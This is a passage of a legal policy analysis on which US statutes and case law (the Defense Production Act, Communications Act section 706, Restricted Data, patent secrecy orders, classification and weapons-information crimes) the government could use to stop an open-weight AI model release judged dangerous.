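An allocation order would rest on a statute, which Truman's did not. But a judge might decide that reserving the only copies of a company's product amounts to requisitioning it. The government would then be claiming a power that Congress once granted and let expire, which could put the President in his weakest position under Justice Jackson's approach. In the tariff ruling of February 2026, judges declined to read the word "regulate" as including a power to tax imports, so they will probably be reluctant to read "allocate" as including a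 power to ban publication.

An allocation order would also be slower than an export letter. A 2012 executive order lets the Commerce Secretary allocate most goods, but the President must approve the findings about the civilian market. In Case A, officials would do better to send the export letter and use the DPA, if at all, to obtain a copy of the model for defensive work.

### The threat against Anthropic

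The Pentagon came close to using the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, when Secretary Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make the company drop its limits on military use of Claude. According to the AP, defence officials saw the Act as a way to get broader authority to use the company's products, even without its approval.

Lawyers disagreed about how to describe this demand. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the description depended on what the government was asking for, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. The Pentagon could say it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold if it wanted the existing model under different contract terms, but a demand to retrain the model would be an order for a product that did not exist. Anthropic could also have argued that its usage limits were among its regular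 terms of sale.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, took the second view. They described the demand as an attempt to make a private company redesign its product's safety architecture, and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Some experts told the AP that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge.

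No court considered the question. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, and turned to the supply-chain designation instead.

Even if the Pentagon had won, the precedent would help little in Case A, because the official there wants a company to supply less to everyone except the government. Hegseth wanted a company to supply more to the government, which is at least the kind of thing Congress designed the Act to do.

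A controversial order could also make the Act harder to renew. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Defence officials who rely on the Act for munitions might therefore oppose using it against an AI developer, especially a few days before it expires.

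### Demanding information

Section 705 may be the most useful part of the Act for this purpose. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. He can also inspect records and take sworn testimony. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it, and a wilful refusal can bring the same fine and prison term as disobeying a priority order.

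President Biden used this power for AI in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from theft and sabotage
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company secured them
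- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower figure covered specialised models that might help someone design a pathogen. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

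Critics of the order argued that Congress had written the DPA to get things made in a crisis, and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial product in peacetime. The government answered that section 705 expressly allows industry studies and does not require an emergency. This answer seems fairly strong for a questionnaire about what companies are building, but weaker for permanent safety supervision. No court had ruled on the dispute when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

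Revoking the order did not repeal section 705. An administration could use it again and ask directly about publication, which the 2023 order did not do. BIS could ask a developer:

1. Which models does the company plan to release as open weights in the next six months, and on what dates?
2. Which cloud companies, hardware makers or other outsiders already have the files or will receive them early?
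3. Has the company uploaded the weights to a private page on a hosting site?
4. What did its own tests for biological and cyber capabilities find, including tests on versions without safeguards?
5. Who in the company can order or cancel the upload?

With the answers, officials could test a model weeks before its release and send an export letter to every company that held a copy. In Case A, even a demand sent on Tuesday would help officials find the other copies.

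In Case B, BIS could ask similar questions of the American hosting site, which may know about a Chinese developer's upload before the public does. In Case C, it could ask the site how many people had downloaded the files and whether large mirrors had appeared. Identifying individual downloaders would be harder, because federal privacy law limits what online services can disclose about their users.

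Before using this power, an official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that it doesn't already have adequate data from another source. Companies can ask the government to keep their answers confidential. A demand to one company would be quicker than a survey of the whole industry, which would normally need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

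Section 705 authorises BIS only to collect information, so a developer could answer every question truthfully and upload the weights the same day. BIS could require the developer to report its plans as soon as it made them, but could not use section 705 to forbid release until 30 days after the report.

Section 708 of the Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. The section does not expire with the rest of the Act. Open-weight developers could use it to agree on common tests and a delay before publication. But preparing an agreement takes time. When Trump authorised the Pentagon to use this procedure for munitions in June 2026, a defence official said he had been working on an agreement since about September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

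### Closing a communications facility

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the President close certain communications facilities or put them under a government department's control. He must first issue a proclamation, and the conditions it must declare depend on the communications technology.

The President can invoke the provision on radio stations by proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. That provision also covers some other devices that emit signals, but only if they could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away, which excludes servers. To invoke the provision on facilities "for wire communication", he must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A finding that a model is dangerous would not be enough, unless he could connect it to a threatened war.

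The President might try to rely on an unrelated conflict, such as the 2026 war with Iran, because Congress did not expressly require a link between the war and the facility being closed. But he must also consider the closure necessary for national security and defence. Judges usually defer to the President on that question, though they might be less willing to do so if the war were plainly a pretext.

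Presidents have rarely used these powers. Roosevelt invoked the radio power days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and amateur operators stayed off the air for most of the war. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942. In the 1950s the government relied on section 706 for a plan to keep enemy bombers from navigating by American broadcasts. No President appears to have closed a private communications facility under section 706 since the Second World War.

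The internet revived interest in section 706. In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a bill on cyber emergencies, which critics called an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President broader power over communications networks and that their bill would be more precise. Congress did not pass the bill.

It is unclear whether section 706 covers a website or a data centre. The government would cite the statute's definition of wire communication, which includes transmitting writing and signals of all kinds by cable, along with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Files travel from a data centre to a user largely by cable. In a 2010 case about internet regulation, Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire.

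A hosting company would reply that Comcast carries other people's messages, while a website is one of the parties communicating. A newspaper office does not become a telephone facility because reporters phone in their stories. The same provision lets the President suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress was thinking of the telephone and telegraph companies that the Commission regulated. The hosting company probably has the better argument about its website. A data centre is a closer case, particularly if it contains equipment that carries traffic for other networks.

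Even if the government won that argument, closing a data centre to remove one file would be far too broad, because it would also shut down other customers' services. Officials could instead take control of the hosting site's servers and delete the weights, but the government would have to compensate the owner. Meanwhile, the developer could upload another copy to a server abroad, where section 706 does not apply.

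## Secrecy laws: nuclear data, patent secrecy orders and classification

Each of the secrecy laws covers a narrow kind of information, and the model in Case A probably falls outside all of them. They still look like a more natural way to stop a publication than export controls or the Defense Production Act, because they deal with information directly, while those two treat weights as something a company ships or supplies.

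### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of information called Restricted Data. As the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* sets out, it includes all information concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

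Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it or removes it from the category. No official has to mark it or even know about it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

The Act has no exclusion for published material like the one that weakens the export rules. Under the government's reading, Restricted Data posted on the internet is still Restricted Data. That would help officials in Case C, where the host could otherwise argue that the files are already public.

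The criminal provisions are sections 224 to 227 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Section 224 matters most here because it covers anyone who has Restricted Data, lawfully or not, and communicates it to someone else. The maximum sentence is life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years if the person only has reason to believe the data will be used that way. Section 225 punishes people who acquire the data with that intent, and section 226 punishes those who alter or destroy it. Section 227 imposes a fine of up to $12,500 on officials, contractors and licensees who knowingly disclose it to an unauthorised person.

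Since 1990, prosecutors have not needed the Attorney General's express direction to bring a case under sections 224 to 226, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code. They still rarely bring one. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, who gave an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data. Prosecutors charged him in 2008 with espionage rather than under these sections. Mark and Scher also note that a trial over leaked secrets can expose more secrets.

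Section 232 of the Atomic Energy Act is more useful to an official with three days left. The section, titled "Injunction proceedings" in the U.S. Code, lets the Attorney General ask a court for an order when someone "is about to engage" in a violation. The Act leaves the initial judgment about whether a violation is coming to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose responsibility for Restricted Data now belongs to the Energy Department. If the department shows the court that a violation is coming, the court may grant a temporary restraining order or a longer injunction. The government used this provision in 1979 against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, in *United States v. Progressive*.

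### Whether weights could be Restricted Data

The Act would not apply to Case A as described, because the danger there is biological or cyber and officials cannot add those subjects to the category. The U.S. Code lets them restore certain information they earlier removed, but only if it relates to the design of nuclear weapons.

If the evaluation finds that the model can also produce detailed information about nuclear weapon design, however, the government would argue that the weights are themselves Restricted Data. The definition covers "all" data on the subject regardless of format, and section 224 extends to anything "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. A compressed copy of a secret report is still secret, even though nobody can read it without the right software. Weights that reproduce the report on request could be treated the same way.

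This argument is fairly strong if the model memorised a passage from a leaked document, but much weaker if it works out a design from ordinary physics. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the government asked young physicists with no weapons experience to try to design a bomb. It gave two of them security clearances because any design they produced would be secret from the moment they produced it, but nobody thought their training in physics was Restricted Data. By analogy, a model's answer might be secret even though its general ability to produce the answer was not.

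A ruling that the weights are Restricted Data could also create problems for the government. It would mean that the company had kept nuclear secrets on ordinary servers, with uncleared staff, since it finished training, and every cloud partner with a copy would have the same problem. Selling access through the company's own servers might also be illegal, unless its filters reliably blocked the secret answers. If older open-weight models can produce similar information, thousands of people already have Restricted Data on their laptops, and the Energy Department would have to explain why it was acting against only this company.

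Proving what the model contains would be hard in any case. Nobody can search weights for a bomb design as one searches a document, and Mark and Scher point out that researchers largely do not understand how models work internally. Evaluators have to ask questions and judge the answers, which creates several difficulties:

- A tester who knows the secret may put part of it in the question.
- The model may give a confident answer that is wrong. A wrong design arguably still "concerns" weapon design, but it is poor evidence of danger.
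- Only someone with a clearance can compare the answer with real designs, and telling the company which answers were right would disclose the secret.
- A failure to get the information proves little, since another user may ask better questions or fine-tune the model.

The government would probably have to show a judge its test results in private. It should also warn the developer in writing before suing, because Section 224 requires that the developer at least have reason to believe the data will be used to harm the United States or help another country. A developer that uploads the weights after a specific warning could hardly deny having had reason to believe this.

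### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress an invention that belongs entirely to a private person. The process starts when somebody files a patent application. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies and send any that match to a defence agency. If the agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order (35 U.S.C. § 181).

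An inventor may not expect a secrecy order. Nestor (2026) reports in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the 1971 screening list included inflatable boats and solar generators. Later lists are secret, and the government has released only heavily redacted versions.

Some secrecy orders only forbid export, while others require secure storage and ban all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. In peacetime an order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. Orders made during a war or a declared national emergency can last until some months after it ends. Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force for nearly three decades. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order can lose the patent and faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

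An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift a patent secrecy order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks such petitions are unlikely to succeed, because the inventor may not know why the agency objected.

The government owes compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use it makes of the invention. Under section 183, the inventor can apply to the agency that requested the order once the Patent Office is otherwise ready to grant the patent. If the two cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Or the inventor can wait for the patent and go directly to court. A 1980 House report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

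Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had their patent application placed under a secrecy order that forbade them to speak about the invention. After the order ended, they sued, arguing in part that it had violated the First Amendment. The court refused to consider that claim because the restriction was over, and they settled the case for $63,000 in 2015. Nestor found only two relevant cases that raised a First Amendment challenge to a secrecy order. She thinks the Act as a whole may be constitutional, but that a particular private inventor could have a strong case.

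The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 5,915 to 6,471 in the four years to the end of September 2024, according to Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders in fiscal year 2024, none of them on private inventors, compared with 25 on private inventors the year before. For fiscal 2025, *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent practice, gives second-hand figures of 6,543 orders in force and 18 on private inventors.

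None of this affects a developer that files no patent application. The 1980 House report recognised that an inventor could avoid the risk of a secrecy order by publishing without seeking a patent, and a company that gives its weights away has already accepted that it will not sell them. It could also publish first and apply later, since US patent law generally gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure. Nestor argues that changes to these rules in 2013 made secrecy orders less effective.

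A developer in Case A might have a patent application pending for a training method or an architecture, which officials could check on Tuesday. But a secrecy order would cover the invention in the application, and weights do not usually reveal how a company trained them. Publishing the architecture with the weights might violate the order, in which case the company would have to withhold the whole release or show that the architecture was already public.

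### Classification and privately made information

Most official secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official with the right authority can classify information quickly. Model weights would meet the order's subject requirement, because its list of eligible subjects includes weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

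The order allows an official to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The weights of a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers meet none of these conditions.

Officials would have difficulty arguing that they control the weights because the company lent them a copy for testing. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the National Security Agency does not originate a model by testing it. The agency can classify its own test report, and anyone at the company who reads the report under a secrecy agreement must protect its contents, but the company could still upload the weights.

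If the company trained the model under a government contract, the weights may be information produced for the government, and the contract can require the company to protect them. A standard Pentagon clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their contract without written approval, unless it is already public or comes from qualifying fundamental research. If the contract contains such a clause, an official may be able to stop the release with an email. Selling the Pentagon access to an ordinary commercial model is different, because the company did not make that model for the Pentagon.

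The government's case is even stronger if a model was trained on classified data. Anyone who reproduces or summarises classified information must give the new document the same classification, and an agency would probably treat weights trained on secret reports as equally secret. It could rely on the training records without proving which secrets the model can repeat. The people with access would normally have clearances and have signed nondisclosure agreements.

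Such a finding would cover only the version trained on the secrets. If an agency fine-tunes a public model on intelligence reports, it can classify the result, but everyone else may still share the original. Few developers would plan to publish a model trained on secrets, so this power is more useful against a leak than the launch in Case A.

### What each system would mean for weights

Congress could use any of these systems as a pattern for a law on AI. They differ as follows.

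| | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy order | Ordinary classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The information concerns a listed nuclear subject | Someone files a patent application | An official classifies government information |
| Speed | Automatic, though an injunction requires a lawsuit | Immediate once the agency has reviewed the application and asked for an order | Possible within a day |
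| Standard | No finding of harm needed for the information to be secret | The agency believes disclosure would be detrimental to national security | The official can describe the damage expected |
| Review | A request to declassify, or a court if the government sues | A petition to the Patent Office, then an appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Mainly challenges inside the executive branch |
| Compensation | None for the secrecy itself | Damage caused by the order and government use | None |

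An automatic rule like the one for Restricted Data would be the fastest, but a developer might not know that it applied, because a new model's abilities are often unclear until somebody tests it. In the 1940s, some nuclear scientists similarly feared that publishing any research finding might break the law.

The Energy Department has relaxed the rule for isotope separation, a step in making bomb fuel. Researchers may work openly on most new methods until a method shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities. Congress could likewise leave weights unrestricted until a test showed that the model had a specified dangerous ability. In Case A, the restriction would then begin on Tuesday, giving the developer little warning and the government only until Friday to enforce it.

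The patent system is fairer to the developer because it requires an individual order and a yearly decision to renew, and gives a right to compensation. A law on weights would need a different trigger, such as a duty to notify the government before publishing. Compensation would be hard to calculate for a product the company meant to give away. The company could claim for lost cloud revenue or lost customers for related products, and a leading developer's claims might be very large.

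### Proposals to classify AI research

Some proposals would make AI research secret as well as model weights. Mark and Scher examine a scheme based on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress would authorise agencies to classify certain kinds of research, even when private companies or universities did the work. The scheme would aim to keep dangerous methods from hostile groups and rival states. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science.

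They cite a case in which secrecy seems to have worked. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, relying on their own faulty measurements, turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it.

The main legal objection, which Mark and Scher also set out, is that a ban on publishing research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. When it defended nuclear secrecy, it could point to the known effects of a nuclear bomb, but in 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They think courts are more likely to protect research and algorithms than weights, so classifying research could be harder to defend than restricting the release of one model.

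Voluntary secrecy would also be harder to arrange in practice. Szilard had to persuade a small group of physicists, but AI researchers work in many companies and countries, and Chinese developers publish models close to the frontier. After a dispute with the National Security Agency in the late 1970s, American cryptographers voluntarily sent the agency their papers for review before publication. The arrangement lasted about a decade, then broke down as the field grew and businesses began to use encryption.

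Secrecy can also hide failures. Critics of the nuclear rules argued in 1980 that officials could use them to suppress reports of accidents and contamination, and a new classification law for AI might similarly stop researchers from reporting a dangerous flaw. Such a law would also do little about Case A, because the company has already trained its model and may have used published methods.

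## Criminal laws on spreading weapons information

Unlike secrecy laws, which apply mainly because of what the information is, the criminal laws on weapons and terrorism depend mainly on what the person spreading it intends or knows. This makes them a poor fit for a company that gives the same file to everybody. Their one advantage in Case A is that they are already in force, and no official has to issue an order first.

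| Section of title 18 | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842(p)(2)(A) | Distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence | 20 years |
| 842(p)(2)(B) | Distributing such information to a person | Knowledge that this person intends such a use | 20 years |
| 175 | Making or holding a biological weapon, or assisting a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge | Life |
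| 229 | Making or holding a chemical weapon, or assisting anyone to do so | Knowledge | Any term of years (life or the death penalty if someone dies) |
| 2339A | Providing material support for listed crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support is for such a crime | 15 years (life if someone dies) |
| 2339B | Providing material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knowledge of the designation or of the group's terrorism | 20 years (life if someone dies) |
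| 2 | Aiding and abetting any federal crime | Intent to help the crime succeed | Same as for the crime itself |

### How Congress wrote section 842(p)

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, somebody posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing anyone who distributed information on making explosives while intending or knowing that it would "likely be used" for a crime. The Senate approved her proposal unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a request for a study. The Senate then voted 51–48 against trying to restore her text.

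The US Department of Justice (1997) carried out the study and found at least 50 publications on the subject in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts on a single website. It supported a new law but warned Congress that the word "knows" in Feinstein's wording could be read too broadly or too narrowly. On the broad reading, the law would punish almost any public distribution, including an encyclopaedia article, because some unknown reader might misuse the information. On the narrow reading, it would hardly punish anyone, since courts usually say that a person knows a future result only if they are aware that it is "practically certain".

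The department's solution was to base liability on what the distributor knows about a particular recipient's present intentions. A bookseller would have to refuse a customer who announced that he was planning an attack, but could keep selling the book to everyone else. The department also considered a lower standard, "reasonable cause to believe" that a recipient would misuse the information. It thought this standard more vulnerable in court because it might deter a publisher who merely knew that suspicious people were in the audience.

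Congress passed a narrower version of the department's draft in August 1999. The law requires a federal crime of violence, whereas the department had suggested any federal offence and many state and local ones. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 842* lists no later change to the provision.

### Whether posting a model could violate it

Some of the elements are easy to meet. Posting on the internet is clearly distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), and "any person" includes a company. The definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes any weapon involving a biological agent, so the law could apply to a model that helps with biological attacks, but it doesn't apply to one that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking.

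Weights are a less obvious case of "information pertaining to, in whole or in part," the making of a weapon. A prosecutor could argue, as with nuclear secrets, that weights contain the instructions for making a weapon if the model produces them on request. The developer would answer that a model trained on most of the public internet is no more "about" weapons than a library is. I think the prosecutor could win this point with a good enough evaluation of the model, though no court has considered it.

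The government would also have to identify a federal crime of violence. The Congressional Research Service gave a two-part definition of that term, but in 2018 the Supreme Court found the broader part unconstitutionally vague in a deportation case. The remaining part covers crimes that have the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. Murder by disease would probably qualify, but possessing a pathogen might not.

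A case against an ordinary developer would fail on the mental state requirement. A company that publishes a model to attract customers or help researchers does not intend anyone to commit a violent crime with it, and it usually does not know who downloads it.

Reported prosecutions have involved people with much clearer purposes. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California whose website carried explosives instructions, pleaded guilty and received a one-year sentence in 2003. Jarrett Smith, a US Army soldier, pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing such instructions, including to an undercover FBI employee, and received 30 months. In figures available in August, TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counted only 12 convictions under all of section 842 in fiscal year 2026. Most of that section covers the handling of explosives, so probably fewer than 12 of the convictions were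 for distributing information.

### Biological and chemical weapons offences

Sections 175 (biological weapons) and 229 (chemical weapons) mainly punish people who make, acquire or keep the weapons. A developer who publishes model weights does none of these things, so the government would have to rely on the sections' bans on assisting others. The ban in section 229 is broader, because it covers assisting any person "in any way", while section 175 covers assisting a foreign state or an organisation.

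Both cover only knowing assistance. A developer might know that its model could help someone make a weapon without knowing that it was helping anyone do so. The Supreme Court has also declined to read section 229 as broadly as its words allow. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the section to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox, because it doubted that Congress meant a chemical weapons law to cover a local assault.

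### Material support for terrorism

Section 2339A covers model weights more clearly than it once did. In 1997 the US Department of Justice doubted that a manual on explosives counted as "material support", which then meant things like training and physical assets. Congress has since widened the definition to "any property, tangible or intangible", which probably includes weights. The section's list of crimes includes biological and chemical weapons offences and some serious attacks on computers, so it could cover either danger in Case A. A supplier can be guilty even if nobody carries out the attack.

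But the supplier must know or intend that the support is "to be used" for one of those crimes. The department thought that knowing this also meant being practically certain the support would be used that way, and concluded that prosecutors could rarely rely on knowledge alone.

Section 2339B has a lower mental requirement. The Supreme Court considered it in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case brought by people who wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a US-designated terrorist organisation, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could make even this teaching a crime. The government would have to prove only that the teachers knew what kind of organisation they were helping, not that they wanted to promote terrorism.

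A developer that posted its model publicly would have a good defence, even though members of designated groups could download it, because the section punishes providing support *to* an organisation. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that it left people free to speak independently, and that it applied to speech directed to a terrorist group or coordinated with it. A developer would be in serious trouble if it gave such a group early access to its model.

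### Aiding and abetting through a general service

The general law on aiding and abetting applies to every federal crime, but only once someone has committed the crime, so it cannot apply on the day of the upload. The helper must also want the crime to succeed, and expecting that it will probably happen isn't enough. In 1997, the US Department of Justice doubted that publishing something to the general public could ever count as aiding a crime if the publisher didn't know of a particular recipient.

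In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a claim against companies that serve everyone and know that some users are terrorists. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a civil statute on aiding terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, had done too little to remove the group, and had recommended its posts through their algorithms.

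The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing, and that the companies had treated the Islamic State much as they treated a billion other users. In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning to Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers, which allegedly knew that some dealers were supplying traffickers.

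An open-weight developer has even less contact with its users than Twitter does, because it may never learn their names and cannot close their accounts. The government's best answer is a qualification in *Taamneh*, where the Court accepted that some goods might be so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding an attack. Weights that give serious help with a biological weapon might qualify. But the Court's example involves a supplier dealing with a terrorist group, not one that publishes to everybody.

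### Instructions and the First Amendment

A developer who faced prosecution might cite *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Hardly any publication would meet that test, because readers normally have time to think before acting.

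But *Brandenburg* applies to advocacy, and publishing weights is not advocacy. Courts treat practical help with a crime differently. The US Department of Justice gave the example of someone who teaches a friend in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April. The teacher can be guilty of aiding tax fraud even though the fraud is not imminent.

The best-known case on published instructions concerned a manual for contract killers that Paladin Press sold by mail order. James Perry bought a copy, followed much of its advice, and murdered three people for money in 1993. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded, for its motion only, that it had intended criminals to use the book.

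The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Fourth Circuit revived it in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). Judge Luttig's opinion held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who acts with the purpose of assisting crime, even if the audience is large. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

One precedent that Luttig cited, *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), could help the government. The Ninth Circuit upheld convictions of people who had distributed a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets. It held that the program was too closely involved in the crime for the First Amendment to protect it. The decision suggests that a court could treat weights, which also run on a computer, as a tool for committing a crime. But a general-purpose model has far more uses than a program for bookmakers.

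The developer would rely on Luttig's caution that the First Amendment may sometimes forbid liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information distributed to a large, mixed audience. Without Paladin's admission about its intent, the families would have had a much harder case.

These precedents are more useful against somebody who removes a model's safeguards, fine-tunes it on attack methods and advertises it to would-be attackers. The US Department of Justice noted that marketing aimed at criminals can be evidence of intent, especially if the seller's income depends on their business.

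### Case A without a warning

Suppose the government does not share its evaluation with the company. The company still knows, like everyone in the industry, that people strip safeguards from open models and that some of them want to do harm. It would not be surprised if one of its thousands of downloaders was interested in biological weapons.

The company would almost certainly not commit any offence in the table by publishing on Friday. It doesn't want an attack, it knows of nobody who is planning one, and it isn't dealing with a terrorist group. Even if a downloader later killed people with the model's help, *Taamneh* would make an aiding-and-abetting case very difficult.

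### Case A with a warning

Suppose officials hand the chief executive a letter on Tuesday evening. It summarises the evaluation and says that the model gives serious help with a biological attack once someone removes its safeguards. The company can no longer claim that it did not understand the danger. Leaving the letter unopened would not help, because courts generally treat deliberate blindness to a highly probable fact as knowledge.

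The letter still changes the mental-state analysis less than an official might hope, because it gives the company knowledge about the model, while the offences require a purpose or knowledge about a person. A company that publishes anyway may think the evaluators are wrong or that the benefits to medicine outweigh the risk, or it may care more about its launch date, but none of these amounts to wanting an attack. A finding that the model could help an attacker also doesn't make it practically certain that one will use it.

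The answer could change if officials sent a more specific letter, saying that a named group plans to download the weights on Friday and use them in an attack. The company would then know that a particular recipient intends a violent crime, which is close to the wording of section 842(p)(2)(B). If the State Department had designated the group as a terrorist organisation, the company would also risk prosecution under section 2339B.

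Even then, the company could argue that Congress did not mean to stop general publication. The drafters expected a distributor to turn away one customer and keep serving the rest, but a developer with an open download page cannot do that. If knowledge about one reader were enough to make publication a crime, an official could shut down any technical publication by naming a suspicious subscriber. A judge would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by requiring direct dealing between the developer and the group. I would not advise a company to rely on this argument, and the threat of a 20-year sentence might well persuade it to delay publication until the police had found the group.

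The government may not be able to write such a letter, because it would need real intelligence about a plot, and revealing that intelligence to a company could alert the suspects. In Case A, officials have a test result but no known attacker.

A warning matters more under laws that punish recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If people died, a state prosecutor could consider manslaughter charges, and the families could sue for damages. The warning would be strong evidence in both cases. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it was harmful (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*). That suit is civil and does not concern weapons, but it shows how a plaintiff can use earlier warnings. If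 weights count as speech, the First Amendment might block such claims, because courts have often refused to hold publishers liable for what readers foreseeably did with their information.

Officials can avoid the problem of intent by sending an export-licence letter with the warning. The crime would then be wilfully disobeying the letter, and prosecutors would not have to prove anything about the people who download the model.

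### Prosecution, arrest and seizure before Friday

A prosecution normally follows a completed crime. FBI agents searched Austin's home in January 2002, about 19 months before his sentencing. Smith's case took 11 months from arrest to sentence. If a company published a model's weights, copies would spread long before the company went to trial.

Arresting someone on Thursday would require probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that the person has committed a crime. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, and section 842(p) doesn't cover attempts. Prosecutors could charge two employees with conspiring to violate it, but only if both wanted someone to use the model for violence. The material-support laws do cover attempts, but prosecutors would again have to prove the required state of mind. Arresting the engineer due to upload the files would not stop a colleague from uploading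 them.

Seizing the weights would be more effective if agents could find every copy, but the company may keep backups with several cloud providers. A judge can approve a search warrant within hours, sometimes by telephone, but only on probable cause that the files are evidence or instruments of a crime. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), an obscenity case, the Supreme Court held that officials may take a single copy of a publication as evidence but may not remove it from circulation on probable cause alone. If weights are speech, that rule would bar agents from seizing every copy on probable cause alone.

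The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 is another obstacle because it restricts searches for material that someone intends to publish in a book, newspaper or similar form. In 1990, while investigating hackers, the Secret Service took computers holding drafts of a forthcoming book from the Texas publisher Steve Jackson Games, and the book came out late. A federal judge later awarded the company about $50,000 in damages under the Act. Agents in Case A might avoid this outcome, because the Act allows a seizure where there is reason to believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. They would still need a valid warrant.

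Threatening prosecution is easier for the government than a raid and could work within days, because a company's lawyers may advise it to delay publication even if they expect to win in court. But a prosecutor who threatens charges that no reasonable reading of the law supports risks engaging in the kind of coercion the Supreme Court condemned in *Bantam Books*. The threat could also put the government in court sooner than it wanted. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* sued before anyone had charged them, and the Court heard their case because they faced a credible risk of prosecution.

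Congress has also let the government seek civil injunctions to prevent some of these crimes, including biological and chemical weapons offences and support for terrorist organisations. An injunction could bind the company before Friday, but the government would have to show that a violation was coming. Against a developer with no link to any attacker, the government would have the same difficulty proving knowledge and intent as in a prosecution.

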